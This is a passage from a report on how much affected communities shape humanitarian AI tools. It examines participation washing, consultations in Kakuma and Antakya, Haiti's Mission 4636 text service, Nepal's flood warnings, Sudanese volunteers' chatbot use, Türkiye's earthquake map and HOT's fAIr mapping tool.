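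Refugees need to understand a model as well as have authority over it. If they could veto a model that ranks households by phone records, but nobody had told them that it misses people without phones, they might approve it and leave out their poorest neighbours. The refugee writer Bahana Mirindi Hydrogene sees a lack of both understanding and authority in Kakuma. *A new approach to refugee inclusion* (XUNICEF News and Views, 2025) summarises Hydrogene's argument that agencies often pick refugee leaders for popularity or convenience, and that these leaders lack the training and authority to influence complex policy.

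The Kakuma exercise cannot establish whether lack of knowledge or lack of power is the bigger obstacle, because nobody compared refugees who had more knowledge with refugees who had more power. Suge also directs FilmAid Kenya, which helped run the exercise. But the Antakya residents learned enough in a workshop to make practical recommendations, and no agency had to follow them, which lack of power can explain and lack of knowledge cannot.

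### Participation washing and a test for it

Bondre, drawing on work by Sloane, Birhane and their colleagues, lists three practices that critics call participation washing. Organisations describe badly paid work such as data labelling as community engagement, treat whoever is easiest to reach as representative, or hold consultations to make a technology they have already chosen look legitimate.

*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of participation washing, which covers any consultation that gives communities no real decision-making authority, as well as co-design that relies on unpaid community labour.

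That definition is too broad, since it would cover the Antakya workshops and probably CDAC Network's own focus groups. It also doesn't distinguish an agency that openly says "we want your advice, but we will decide" from one that claims the community designed its system. Participation washing is better defined as presenting a system as participatory when the people consulted had no influence on it. A consultation that is honest about giving people no influence may still be inadequate, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

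A useful test is to ask which decision the participants could have changed. One way to apply it is to work out what would have happened if they had said the opposite, and who could have overruled them. People sometimes approve a good plan as it stands, so a lack of changes is no sign of participation washing if they had a real chance to stop the plan.

| Decision | Residents in Antakya | Participants in Kakuma |
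|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the tool | No, it already existed | No tool was up for decision |
| Whether an agency uses the tool | They could advise, but the Red Cross could ignore them | No tool was up for decision |
| What the organisers recommend to agencies | Yes, in the prototype label | Possibly, in the SAFE AI framework |
| Whether agencies follow the recommendations | No | No |

The Antakya residents influenced the label but had no control over the model. If 22 of the 24 had opposed the model, Nesta would presumably have written a label advising against it, but the Red Cross could have kept using it anyway. Nesta fairly described the workshops as a test of whether such a label was feasible. Advertising the model as "approved by the people of Antakya" would be participation washing.

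The decision that refugees in Kakuma could most clearly influence was what to write in the SAFE AI framework, which CDAC Network was developing with two partners. McElhinney writes that guidance from refugees shaped the framework's foundations. This is plausible, since the March 2025 draft differed materially from the version launched in May 2026. But McElhinney describes broad themes and does not name a rule that refugees added, removed or rewrote. The framework's account of its own development records how many people took part, but does not connect any rule to something they asked for.

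Readers therefore cannot tell what the consultation in Kakuma added to the framework. CDAC Network could fix this by listing participants' main requests and stating which rule each one led to or why it was rejected. The rules would still be voluntary for aid agencies, but people in Kakuma could check the claim that their input shaped the rules.

The test has weaknesses, since an agency could pass it by letting residents choose the colours of an app while deciding alone who gets food. Participants should therefore say which decisions matter most to them before anyone judges how much influence they had. Influence can also be slow. A comment from Kakuma might persuade a donor two years later, when no one can trace the connection any more. Organisations that rely on such effects can reasonably say they hope participants will have influence, but they should not claim to have given them any.

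### How often participation changes a decision

Nobody seems to have counted how often participation changes decisions about humanitarian AI. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of general AI research. In the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, most participants could not influence the main aims. According to *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder. Both reviews assessed how much authority participants had, but not how often participation changed decisions. Other critics often cite the same 80 projects, which can make the evidence look larger than it is.

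Many humanitarian tools come from companies, so commercial practice matters. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the UN and the OECD, to learn why they recommend involving the people an AI system affects. One of the five main reasons was to rebalance decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed 10 of them about what they did in practice. Companies involved outsiders, but mostly for commercial reasons such as giving customers a better product or complying with rules. The researchers conclude that these practices largely fail to deliver the benefits the guidance expects.

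When a company sells a targeting tool, its customer is the aid agency. Its designers may follow normal good practice in software development, listening carefully to the agency's data staff and adding every feature they ask for, without speaking to the households that the tool will score or giving them any say.

The survey covered AI work in general, and most respondents came from an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. The interviewees were survey respondents who volunteered to talk further. But an earlier study by Groves and colleagues, which Kallina and colleagues cite, had a similar result. It deliberately included practitioners who favoured involving people, and even these practitioners rarely reported any public participation at their workplaces. The practitioners blamed the time and money it would take.

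Formal government procedures have not reliably done better. Pandey and Saxena examined public participation in Detroit over Project Green Light, a police surveillance programme, and found that the process was fully documented but produced no change. Tawana Petty, who had spent years organising against facial recognition in the city, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena chose Detroit, like Allegheny County, as an illustrative case.

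Participation sometimes changes a system's design, as when workshops in Nepal led the team to remove ethnicity from its model of relief items. Ethnicity was one input in a prototype whose developers were looking for advice, and they could remove it without cancelling a contract or asking a donor for more money. Letting people refuse a whole system is much harder, and neither the residents of Antakya nor the refugees in Kakuma had that option.

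### Is modest consultation better than none?

Consultation is often worthwhile because participants, as well as the agency, may learn something. A survivor who has seen an animation about satellite images knows that the software can miss damage below the roof. After the next earthquake, that person might recognise why the family's building is missing from a list and ask for an inspection. Survivors can benefit in this way even if the model stays the same and they have no authority over the Red Cross. After taking part in the kind of modest consultation that critics dislike, nearly all of the Antakya participants also said they wanted agencies to involve people like them.

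Stricter standards could also lead some agencies to consult no one, if they believe that anything short of a veto counts as participation washing. Consultation is useful even when an agency can't yet share control of a model, because it can reveal problems such as text messages sent in the wrong language.

But consulting people and then ignoring them can leave them worse off. They give up their time and may stop answering, which makes it harder for the next organisation to learn about a serious mistake. Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly getting no response is itself a harm, because it wears down people's sense that they can address those in power. The agency can still truthfully tell a donor that it consulted the community. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila warn in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* that participatory design can reinforce power imbalances even when the designers mean well.

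Whether a consultation is useful or harmful therefore depends largely on what the organisers promise and what they do afterwards. McElhinney and colleagues advise organisations to tell communities which decisions are open to them and which the organisation has no authority to share. In Antakya, the Red Cross could have promised beforehand to reply publicly to each recommendation within three months. It could also have agreed to use the model only for first estimates if participants asked for that. Either promise would have required few resources compared with the workshops and would have given the residents a decision they could change.

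AI is also making weak consultation easier. Besides reanalysing old feedback, an agency can use a language model to predict what a community would say. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* warns that such predictions can look like participation without the relationships real consultation needs. In their continuing tests, Vinck and Pham found that language models handle plainly stated needs such as food and shelter reasonably well, but do worse when fear, stigma or culture shapes what people say. A refugee who is afraid of a camp official may only hint at that fear, and a local facilitator who notices the hint can ask another question.

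## Is there time for participation after a sudden disaster?

Participation is too slow for the first hours after an earthquake. A team searching a collapsed building does not have time to ask another question, as a facilitator in a refugee camp does, and nobody can sensibly hold a workshop about a model. Lack of time is a much weaker objection to participation in decisions made weeks later, and it does not apply to anything an agency could have settled before the disaster.

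### Which decisions come when

The table shows roughly when algorithms come into use around an earthquake and what participation seems realistic at each point. The order is much the same for floods, but a forecast often gives a day or more of warning.

| Period | What an algorithm may help decide | Realistic participation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which areas are at risk, what triggers a warning or payment, whether to use a damage model at all | Surveys, workshops, agreed limits, the chance to refuse a tool |
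| First hours | Where to search, whom to evacuate | Residents report what they see; agencies follow rules agreed earlier |
| First days | Which districts get food, water and inspectors first | Local speakers translate and locate messages; residents check a sample of the results |
| First weeks | Which households get tents or cash | Short meetings, quick corrections to lists |
| Later months | Who qualifies for rebuilding money | Full consultation or co-design, appeals, a review of the tools |

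The decisions that matter most to a single family tend to come late. Louisiana approved its rebuilding formula more than a year after Hurricane Katrina, yet an official cited lack of time as the reason for leaving a flaw in it.

### Damage maps in hours, safeguards in weeks

Speed matters most in damage assessment, because the software can work while roads are still blocked and show agencies where to send their few inspectors. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes how such software is used in the first hours and days. Utkar writes for Omdena, which supplies these tools, but acknowledges that the models can mistake shadows and debris for damage and that local experts need to review the results.

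Nepal's rules require a first rapid assessment within 24 hours. Shudarshan Hamal, who works for the Nepali mapping company NAXA, says in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI must be built with national systems and local realities in mind* that this rarely happens. He believes AI could cut the time to one to three hours, but this has not yet been measured. Assessments without such tools can take far longer. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, the official damage assessment took 600 experts 66 days, according to *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010), a post on crisis mapper Patrick Meier's blog, iRevolutions.

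McElhinney and colleagues say a medium-risk tool typically takes one to two weeks to go through their SAFE AI framework. An agency that had started on the day of the Haiti earthquake, 12 January 2010, would have finished between 19 and 26 January. By 23 January, officials had declared the search for survivors over, and rescuers had found 132 people alive in the rubble, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that studies technology in crises. The process would have been little use for a model that guided the search.

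Under the framework, agencies would do this work early. It is presented as best suited to crises where aid operations are already running, and as a help in planning for sudden ones. Starting early is sensible, but a tool approved beforehand may behave differently after the disaster. McElhinney and colleagues warn that mass displacement can make a model's training data out of date without anyone noticing. An agency would still need a quick local check, such as asking residents to help compare the model's grades with 20 real houses, which might take an afternoon.

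### Haiti's text message service

After the 2010 earthquake, people in Haiti and Haitians abroad showed how much affected people can contribute within days. The earthquake killed more than 230,000 people and disabled the emergency phone service, but most text messages still got through. *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* (Meier and Munro, 2010) describes how a group of technologists took 48 hours to build Mission 4636, named after the number that people could text for free. Meier worked for Ushahidi, a non-profit that makes mapping software, and Munro, then a doctoral student at Stanford, coordinated the translators.

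Most messages were in Haitian Creole, which few foreign responders understood. The software showed each message to a volunteer, who translated it into English by hand, chose a category and clicked on the location on a map. The service then passed the result to responders, mainly the US military. One message reported people trapped in a church, and another said that the general hospital would run out of supplies within a day (Munro, 2010, *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti*).

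Online maps lacked many streets, so the volunteers helped each other in a chat room. When one could not find a place called Thomassin, another supplied the coordinates and wrote, "I know this place like my pocket." A third recognised a clinic mentioned in a message as a cousin's hospital. A current language model could do much of the translation, but it might not be able to locate an unmapped street.

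About 2,000 volunteers in at least 49 countries took part, most of them members of the Haitian diaspora. Paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais gradually took over and did about a quarter of all the work. Together they handled some 80,000 messages, which yielded 45,000 separate, relevant reports. Messages typically reached responders within ten minutes of arriving, according to the two accounts from 2010, or five, according to Munro's 2012 summary on his blog, Jungle Light Speed. According to Chang's *Translator Fast-Tracks Haitian Creole*, Microsoft's researchers received a request for an automatic Creole translator only on 19 January, a week after the earthquake.

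The volunteers seem to have been fairly accurate as well as fast. When several of them processed the same message, they agreed on the emergency category 94% of the time, excluding two categories that people had used inconsistently. They could still have been wrong when they agreed, because two people can make the same mistake. Creole speakers typically placed messages slightly closer to the true location than a group of students in Boston did, and took under five minutes, while the students took over four hours. The best locations came from students correcting the Creole speakers' work, so a second check helped even when the people doing it had never seen Haiti. Munro, who made these comparisons, was evaluating a service he had run.

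The worst delays were caused by replies to general advice, not by the volunteers. The Thomson Reuters Foundation had helped to publicise the number, and then began using it to send out this advice. The replies outnumbered unprompted messages by at least ten to one. They held up the service for hours on the first day, and the coordinators took three days to find the cause.

### What Haitians could decide

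Haitians did most of the work but made few of the main decisions. A small group, mostly from outside Haiti, designed the service, and the US military decided which messages it would act on. Volunteers did influence some details. They introduced the team to OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, and at least 50 of them answered senders directly, for example with directions to food or a clinic. But many volunteers were wealthier than most Haitians, so even a vote among them would not have represented the people sending the texts.

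Students at Tufts University, near Boston, were using Ushahidi's software to plot reports from Haiti on a public "crisis map". In the second week, they began adding texts sent to 4636. Ushahidi removed the phone numbers but left in names that people had typed. According to Jungle Light Speed, most people in Mission 4636 opposed publishing the texts, and doing so exposed the identities of people at risk. A researcher later interviewed 15 people whose messages were on the map. All remembered 4636, but only two knew about the map or the project behind it.

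Lack of time does not explain this. According to Munro, Mission 4636 had asked Ushahidi to publish only the categories and locations, and hundreds of Haitians were in a chat room where anyone could have asked their opinion in minutes.

### What the crisis map achieved, and who got the credit

In *New information technologies and their impact on the humanitarian sector*, Meier (2011) argues that the map was useful. The head of the US emergency management agency called it the most comprehensive and up-to-date map available to aid workers. Meier also quotes an email from the US Marine Corps crediting the map with saving lives every day. The email gives the example of a team that went to an area outside Grand Goâve and evacuated two old women and a girl with serious injuries.

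Munro gives a different account of what seems to be the same rescue. He says two members of the Haitian diaspora, a graphic designer in Montreal and a writer in France, processed the reports, which went to the responders without passing through the map. The Marines then thanked only the students.

Meier and Munro broadly agree that few of the texts reached the map. Meier puts the share at about 2% of the 80,000, while Munro says 5% went through software run by international non-profits. Munro is therefore clearly right about who did the work. It is harder to say what the map achieved, because a small number of urgent texts could still have mattered a great deal, and the map also held reports from radio, email and social media. Munro wrote in 2010 that many organisations used it as their main source of crisis reports. The claim that the text service saved hundreds of lives also comes from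 the responders, and no one appears to have traced the messages to their outcomes. Munro later said that the service mostly helped to direct supplies to groups of people outside the capital and played little part in search and rescue.

The map was also less reliable than its reputation. One review found that volunteers had filed about half of the messages under a main category that didn't match the sender's main point, though another put the error rate at 36%.

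Early reports gave most of the credit to Ushahidi. *In Haiti's Hour of Need, Texting "4636" Became a Lifeline* (Connell, 2010) described the volunteers as working through Ushahidi's website. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), written by two people who had worked on the map, left out the paid workers in Mirebalais. This matters because an agency that thinks foreign students did the work will look for foreign students next time. Munro recommends ten local workers for every international one.

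Another dispute was about whether the texts could show where buildings had collapsed. European Commission researchers found that texts and damage clustered in the same places, and Meier presented this as a fast alternative to the official assessment. Ball, Klingner and Lum (2011), writing for the human rights technology group Benetech in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*, replied that the texts mostly showed where there were buildings.

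Suppose 200 of 1,000 buildings collapse in one district, and its residents send 50 texts. In another, 40 of 100 buildings collapse, and residents send 5. The district with more collapsed buildings sends more texts, but the text counts don't show that a building in the smaller district was twice as likely to collapse. When Benetech accounted for the number of buildings, more texts went with slightly less damage, perhaps because people had left the worst streets before texting. iRevolutions' *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech* (2011) sums up the disagreement as one study finding a positive correlation and the other a negative one.

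Benetech had the better argument, since a map of buildings can exist before the earthquake and takes up none of responders' time. But most of the texts were requests for food, water or medical help, and Ball and colleagues praised the service for communicating such needs. Even with fast software, agencies still need residents' reports, because a damage model cannot show that a hospital is running out of supplies.

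### Flood warnings in the Mahakali basin

In the Mahakali basin, in the far west of Nepal, NAXA and its partners did most of the work before the flood. Municipal staff and volunteers used to warn people door to door, and could not always reach the households most at risk in time. NAXA's platform, DASTAA, combines flood models with household surveys to rate each household's risk as high, medium or low. Hamal says the company has been adding AI gradually, and that the clearest early use of AI was in mapping hazards.

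GSMA's *Digital and spatial technology for anticipatory action in Nepal*, a case study by the mobile industry body that funded part of the project with British government money, and Hamal's interview together show who decided what:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which households to survey | NAXA planned to cover five of one municipality's ten wards; the municipality insisted on every household |
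| What the warnings say | Residents and officials helped to draft more than 40 message templates |
| What happens at each warning level | The project partners and local governments agreed on this together |
| How to rate a household's risk | The partners developed the ratings, and local governments endorsed them |
| What happens if a household disputes its rating | Hamal raises this as an open question |

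Without the municipality's insistence, families in the other five wards would have had no risk rating. But officials made that decision, and neither account shows residents influencing the ratings. Young people from the area helped collect the data, and households received printed copies of their risk profiles in local languages. Families could therefore at least see how the system rated them, which Syrian refugees in Lebanon could not do with the formula that selected them for cash.

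The surveys began in January 2024 and the ratings were ready in June. On 5 July, Nepal's weather service issued a forecast that set off the agreed warnings. The next evening, messages went out by phone call, text, siren, social media and visits to people's homes. Officials ordered evacuations at 2 p.m. on 7 July, and the project sent cash to local disaster committees, which moved 500 vulnerable people to safety. In one municipality, 624 millimetres of rain fell in 24 hours. About two days passed between the forecast and the evacuation order, far too little time to survey thousands of households or agree on the wording of a warning.

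GSMA reports that there were no casualties in the three places where the project was active, and that more than 80% of households that received the project's messages reported preparing for the flood. The project also gave 870 households about $32,000 in total, or roughly $37 each. The results are encouraging, but they come from the funder and the company. Neither compares the area with similar places that lacked the system, and some families would have prepared anyway. The case study also gives two different figures, 16,000 and 11,000, for the number of households with risk assessments.

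The project revealed faults that its designers could correct before the next flood. Voice messages worked better than texts for people who had trouble reading. Women, who were often the main carers, acted readily on warnings but did not always receive them directly, partly because households shared phones. NAXA therefore changed its approach to reach them.

### Panels, rules and reviews

Agencies could prepare for participation by keeping a panel of residents ready, agreeing on rules in advance and reviewing each tool after use. They have tried advance rules and reviews, but most existing standing groups serve other purposes.

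After the Haiti earthquake, Ushahidi helped to set up the Standby Task Force, a group of trained volunteers who can start mapping immediately after a disaster. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* describes how the UN asked these volunteers for help as the war in Libya intensified in March 2011. People from Libya joined the work on condition that the map stayed private. When the UN made a version public, every Libyan volunteer left. The task force supplied labour quickly, but the Libyans had no real power over the project except to stop working on it.

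Mahakali's disaster committees are closer to a residents' panel, because they are local and had agreed on their role before the flood. They handled cash and evacuations, but there is no sign that they could reject the software. No one seems to have tried a standing panel of residents with power over an agency's emergency algorithms. After an earthquake, its members might be dead, homeless or out of reach, so it would need deputies and perhaps some members living abroad, as many of Haiti's translators did.

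Rules agreed in advance have a better record, since Mahakali's warnings and payments followed them. Other rules have only been proposed. In 2010 Meier and Munro drafted a code of conduct for text services, which would have let people unsubscribe and kept emergency calls separate from general advice. McElhinney and colleagues want agencies to decide, before using any medium- or high-risk tool, what would make them switch it off and how they would tell the people affected. Residents could help write a similar rule for a damage model. It might let an agency use the model to send out inspectors but never to refuse a grant or demolish a house without a visit.

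A review comes too late for the people it studies, but it can help in the next disaster. The Antakya workshops, held more than a year and a half after the earthquakes, could also help in this way. *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011) aimed to judge whether the crisis map had met real needs. The evaluators planned to work in both Boston and Haiti but dropped the Haiti trip for lack of time and money, so they did not hear from the people who had sent the texts. The evaluation also covered only the first two weeks, although the number of messages peaked in the third.

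They might have reached some of the senders by phone. The Thomson Reuters Foundation phoned 400 people about the advice it had sent them, and reported that 94% found it very useful. But the people it phoned were unusually likely to have texted the word "information", so they may have been keener on the service than most.

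## What happens when local responders choose and run the tools?

Volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a local aid network, began using AI without waiting for an agency to consult them. Most of those who use it open a commercial chatbot on their own phones, though many volunteers in the network struggle to charge a phone. The network now has more than 700 groups and over 26,000 responders, who run community kitchens and support hospitals in a war that began in April 2023.

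These volunteers live through the war, so they are affected people as well as aid workers. They can choose a tool, limit it to certain tasks or stop using it, which is more control than the residents of Antakya had over the damage model. But they have no say in how the tool works. Programmers in Türkiye and volunteer mappers elsewhere have trained their own models. This gives them more influence over the software but also more work.

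### Who uses AI in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

In a November 2026 study, Ali and colleagues surveyed 89 volunteers and interviewed 15 of them, including six who did not use AI. Forty-nine of the 89 said they used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in their emergency work, 30 said they did not, and 10 were unsure.

The sample is not representative of the network. More than a third of the respondents were coordinators or leaders. The study probably missed many volunteers in the worst conditions, because taking part mostly required a connection, a device and relative safety. The study also relies on what respondents said they did, because all but one declined to show the researchers their screens.

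Of the 49 users, 32 used ChatGPT, 27 Gemini and 12 Claude, while six did not know the name of their tool. They mostly used AI to translate, analyse data and write social media posts. Only one worked mainly in English. The most common reasons for not using AI were not knowing how, distrusting the answers and having an unreliable connection. Other volunteers had no need for it. One in River Nile state said a colleague already handled their group's data and reports.

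### Why AI was most useful where it was hardest to check

War cuts volunteers off from doctors and engineers. A chatbot becomes more valuable to them as a result, but they can no longer ask those experts whether its answers are right.

A volunteer who organises food in Khartoum has asked chatbots for activities to calm children frightened by gunfire. The volunteer would also ask AI what to do if, for example, a girl sheltering from the fighting had a seizure, there was no doctor there, and taking her to one would put her life at risk. Bad advice about a seizure is more dangerous than a poor suggestion for a game, because it could kill the girl and perhaps nobody in the shelter would recognise it as bad.

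Another volunteer inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre had no measuring tape and doubted he could return. He gave Gemini photographs and asked whether shadows would fall on the panels. He took its answer to the engineer in charge, who could check it and said he had already accounted for the problem.

Some facts are hard to check because they change too quickly. A volunteer who raises funds said that a project costing $600 to $1,000 when planned could cost a different amount a week later, as prices and exchange rates moved. A model that searches the web can find recent documents but not a market price that nobody has written down. A medical coordinator in Khartoum said that "AI does not know the actual situation," so she used it to organise material but asked other volunteers what a community needed.

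Respondents were fairly cautious overall, though a sizeable minority were not:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI is useful in fast-paced emergency work | 65% | 26% |
| Its information is usually accurate | 42% | 35% |
| I usually need to verify its answers | 71% | 17% |
| In urgent situations, I cannot rely on it without human review | 63% | 21% |
| Inaccurate answers could harm the people we help | 51% | 29% |

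Ali and colleagues recommend never basing a decision with serious consequences on unverified answers alone. That is sensible when a volunteer can wait or ask someone else, but in the shelter the only options may be the chatbot's advice and a guess. The study did not test which would be better for the girl.

### When carrying a phone is dangerous

A volunteer who worked on the front lines in Khartoum said that at the time "having a phone was itself a crime". Armed men could search a phone and treat a message or search history as evidence of support for the other side, which could lead to detention or death. He left his phone at the hospital or hid it, and he did not have it when he was arrested. He would still have been in danger even if a company had made its chatbot perfectly private.

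Volunteers who could safely use a phone set limits on what they typed into AI. A woman who runs safe spaces for women kept lists of aid recipients in an online drive but would not have a chatbot type up a handwritten one. She also did not give chatbots bank account numbers or records of volunteers' payments. A project manager in South Darfur asked AI only for general text, such as a project's objectives, and added the names and budget himself.

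These personal rules protect people only if everyone follows them. Three other volunteers described similar limits, but they seemed to upload names, numbers or original records in their work. Ali and colleagues could not tell whether the volunteers had removed identifying details first. One careless upload could expose a whole team, and the people on the list would have no say in it. An online drive also stores data on a company's computers, so volunteers have to judge which company to trust. Ali and colleagues want providers to explain clearly what they keep and for how long, and to let users prevent storage where possible.

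### How volunteers checked the answers

A volunteer who handles money in Red Sea state checked every detail of AI's figures, and thought that the person who submitted the work should be responsible for any mistakes. Another volunteer wanted people to be able to do a task themselves before they gave it to AI. Otherwise, he warned, "instead of it being your assistant, you become its assistant". He also said that the user, the team or a designated person could review AI's answer before anyone acted on it.

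Volunteers also compared AI's answers with their own records and other evidence. Some compared answers from different models, but a person still had to check the result, since two models can make the same mistake. The person with a working phone often isn't the one who knows the neighbourhood, so even a simple check may require two people and a safe way for them to talk.

Donors also affect how volunteers can use the tools. One volunteer said their team wrote a funding proposal and asked AI only to organise it and make tables, but the donors thought AI had written the whole project. The volunteer did not say whether the team lost the money, but a group that depends on donations for food has good reason to worry about such suspicions. Ali and colleagues suggest that donors judge the evidence for a proposal's claims instead of guessing who wrote it, especially when volunteers have to write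 in English.

### How Turkish volunteers mapped calls for help

After the earthquakes of 6 February 2023, survivors in Türkiye posted their addresses on social media, and relatives and strangers shared the posts. Within hours, Turkish programmers had gathered on the chat platform Discord to turn these posts into a map called Afetharita ("disaster map"). Like Mission 4636 in Haiti, it relied on volunteers who spoke the language, but software did much of the work of reading posts and locating addresses.

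Hugging Face's *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, an account by a volunteer on the site of a company that hosts AI models, explains the steps:

1. People collected posts and screenshots of messages. For screenshots, software first converted the image into text.
2. A language model picked out details such as the address.
3. An outside mapping service converted the address into coordinates.
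4. The website showed the location to rescue teams and volunteers.
5. Another model, added later, labelled what people needed, such as shelter or food.

The programmers took BERT models that others had trained on Turkish text and retrained them on posts in which people had marked the right answers. Retraining the model that sorted needs took about three minutes on one graphics processor, so they could try several versions and keep the best. They also used some closed commercial models, for instance to describe needs that did not fit the categories.

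The team also chose which mistakes the models should avoid, deciding to miss as few needs as possible even if that meant more false alarms. Hugging Face's account calls the choice of performance measure an ethical question. The survivors who wrote the posts do not seem to have taken part in that decision, although some of the programmers were close to the disaster, and one learned during the work that a relative's body had been found.

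The published test scores for one of the group's models, *Deprem NER Training Results*, show what such a choice means. The model found 85% of the labels it should have found, but only 59% in its weakest category. Of the labels it gave, 77% were right. A rescue team could dismiss a false alarm by reading the original post, but it might never see a call for help the software missed.

### What is known of the map's effect

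Gündoğmuş, who helped build the website, says in *How an Open-Source Disaster Map Helped Thousands of Earthquake Survivors* that it opened about 30 hours after the earthquake. The article reports 35 million requests to the service and 627,000 unique visitors. These figures measure web traffic, not how many calls for help the software processed or how many of the locations were correct.

Gündoğmuş also says the map helped AKUT, a Turkish search and rescue association, pull 160 people from the rubble. Gündoğmuş's source is an announcement by a colleague named Furkan, presumably Furkan Kılıç, one of the main developers. But Kılıç told Euronews, "We don't know how many lives were saved with this map," and added that it would be wrong to claim a number. Elci (2023) reports in *Turkey-Syria earthquakes* that the group shared its data with charities that could search the right places.

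Rescuers evidently used the map, and it quite possibly saved lives. To find out how many, someone would have to trace individual rescues and ask whether the team learned the address from the map or from a neighbour. According to Hugging Face's account, false reports of collapsed buildings also hampered the search. A map built from social media could spread such reports as easily as true ones.

The programmers controlled their code but depended on Twitter for messages. Twitter limited how much data outside software could collect, so they wrote to its owner, Elon Musk, to ask for more. Other people with extended access then lent them theirs. On 8 February the government blocked Twitter, citing disinformation. Sedat Kapanoğlu, a well-known programmer who supported the group, told Elci that all rescue operations using Twitter paused during the block. The news site Context reported that the government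 restored access the next day after talks with Twitter. Survivors whose phones had no power or signal could not post, so they could appear on the map only if someone else posted for them.

The volunteers later began deleting personal data, as Turkish law required, and planned to close Afetharita and send visitors to another site. Gündoğmuş asked international organisations to help keep such a tool ready for the next disaster. In *Designing Digital Strategies to Foster Trust, Equity and Dignity*, Polat (2025) interviewed 14 people involved in aid after the earthquakes, including survivors and volunteers, and found that much of the other informal work was also hard to continue as people's needs changed, because it depended on a few individuals.

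### Training a local mapping model with fAIr

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) is a non-profit whose volunteers map places that commercial maps neglect. Its free tool, fAIr, suggests building outlines in satellite or drone images. *An academic insight on the functioning of fAIr* (Herfort and Zanchetta, 2025) explains that users can mark the buildings in a small area, retrain an existing model on those examples and then use their own version to map the rest. Retraining could help where a general model mistakes, for example, a cluster of tin roofs for one large building. Mappers review the suggestions before adding them to the public map.

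In November 2024, researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia tested the first version with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer mapped one place with fAIr and another by hand in JOSM, an established map editor. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) gives the results:

| | Buildings per minute, by hand | Correct, by hand | Buildings per minute, with fAIr | Correct, with fAIr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
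| 14 beginners | 2.9 | 79% | 2.1 | 80% |
| 12 experienced mappers | 5.7 | 93% | 1.8 | 75% |
| All 26 | 4.2 | 86% | 2.0 | 78% |

In this test, fAIr made experienced mappers less accurate and less than half as fast, partly because it often merged separate buildings and they had to repair the shapes. By contrast, NetHope's *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)*, a summary from a group of charities that work together on technology, credits fAIr with "doubling mapping efficiency". HOT has added newer models since the test, which may do better. The organisers prepared the training data themselves, for 24 places around the world, so the test does not show what residents would gain by training a model on streets they know.

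A project in Freetown, Sierra Leone, comes closer to local control. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes it in an article written with a HOT engineer. Students and community members learned to take drone images, map them with fAIr and check the details on the ground. HOT's local coordinator says the tool left more time for fieldwork. The project was meant to help the city cope with heat, but the city council also used the data to plan a new tax on marketplace areas. Even when local people control a model, others may decide how its results are used. The tax may be fair, but a market trader who helped to map shade trees might have wanted to know about it beforehand.

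### fAIr after the Venezuelan earthquakes

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) itself ran fAIr after the earthquakes of 24 June 2026 in Venezuela and sent first results to responders within 24 hours. *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, HOT's description of the data, covers about 220,000 buildings in six areas. The software graded about 22,000 of them as damaged, including 821 as destroyed. HOT treats the grade of a single building as advisory and has more confidence in the totals for small neighbourhoods. In Caracas, much of the damage was inside buildings and could not be seen from above.

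The damage model learned from xBD, an existing collection of labelled images from other disasters, and local people do not appear to have trained it. Volunteers helped to check its results. Sharma counts 600 volunteers in four days in *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*, a presentation by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT). Several volunteers looked at each small area that AI had flagged and marked it "damaged" or "not sure". According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, HOT recorded the damage as confirmed if more than half chose "damaged".

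This procedure catches false alarms but not missed damage, because volunteers saw only the places that the software had flagged. An area with two votes out of five counted as uncertain, as did one where nobody saw any damage. Sharma acknowledges that "multiple people can be wrong as well" and that remote checks need to be combined with data from the ground. Residents could report a flattened house that the software and volunteers had missed, but only if HOT or a responder gave them a way to do so.

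### Choosing a tool and shaping it

The three groups had different kinds of control:

| | Volunteers using chatbots in Sudan | Programmers in Türkiye | Local mappers using fAIr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they refuse the tool or limit its use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can they change what the model learns from? | No | Yes, for the models they retrained | Yes, for building outlines |
| Can they keep the version they have? | Only while the company offers it | Yes, if someone hosts it | Yes, if someone hosts it |
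| What do others control? | Price, access and the storage of data | Twitter's data, the mapping service and donated computing | Satellite images and rented computing |

A volunteer in Sudan who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can switch to Gemini. A company may care about losing customers, but a few thousand volunteers who mostly can't pay have little influence over one that serves the whole world. They can't stop it from raising the price, blocking payments from their country or withdrawing a model they have learned to use. Interviewees in Sudan have already described some of these problems, including payment and currency difficulties and restrictions by platforms. Quality can also change without warning, as it did when Google's translations from Somali became much worse for a time.

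Open-weight models remove part of this dependence. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and run it on their own computer, although the maker usually doesn't release all the training data. A company can't take back a copy that a local group has downloaded. The group can also retrain the model, as the Turkish programmers did, or keep an old version that works well for its language. The original maker still chooses the initial training data and the licence terms. For example, HOT's damage grades for Venezuela can't be used commercially because the xBD images can't be.

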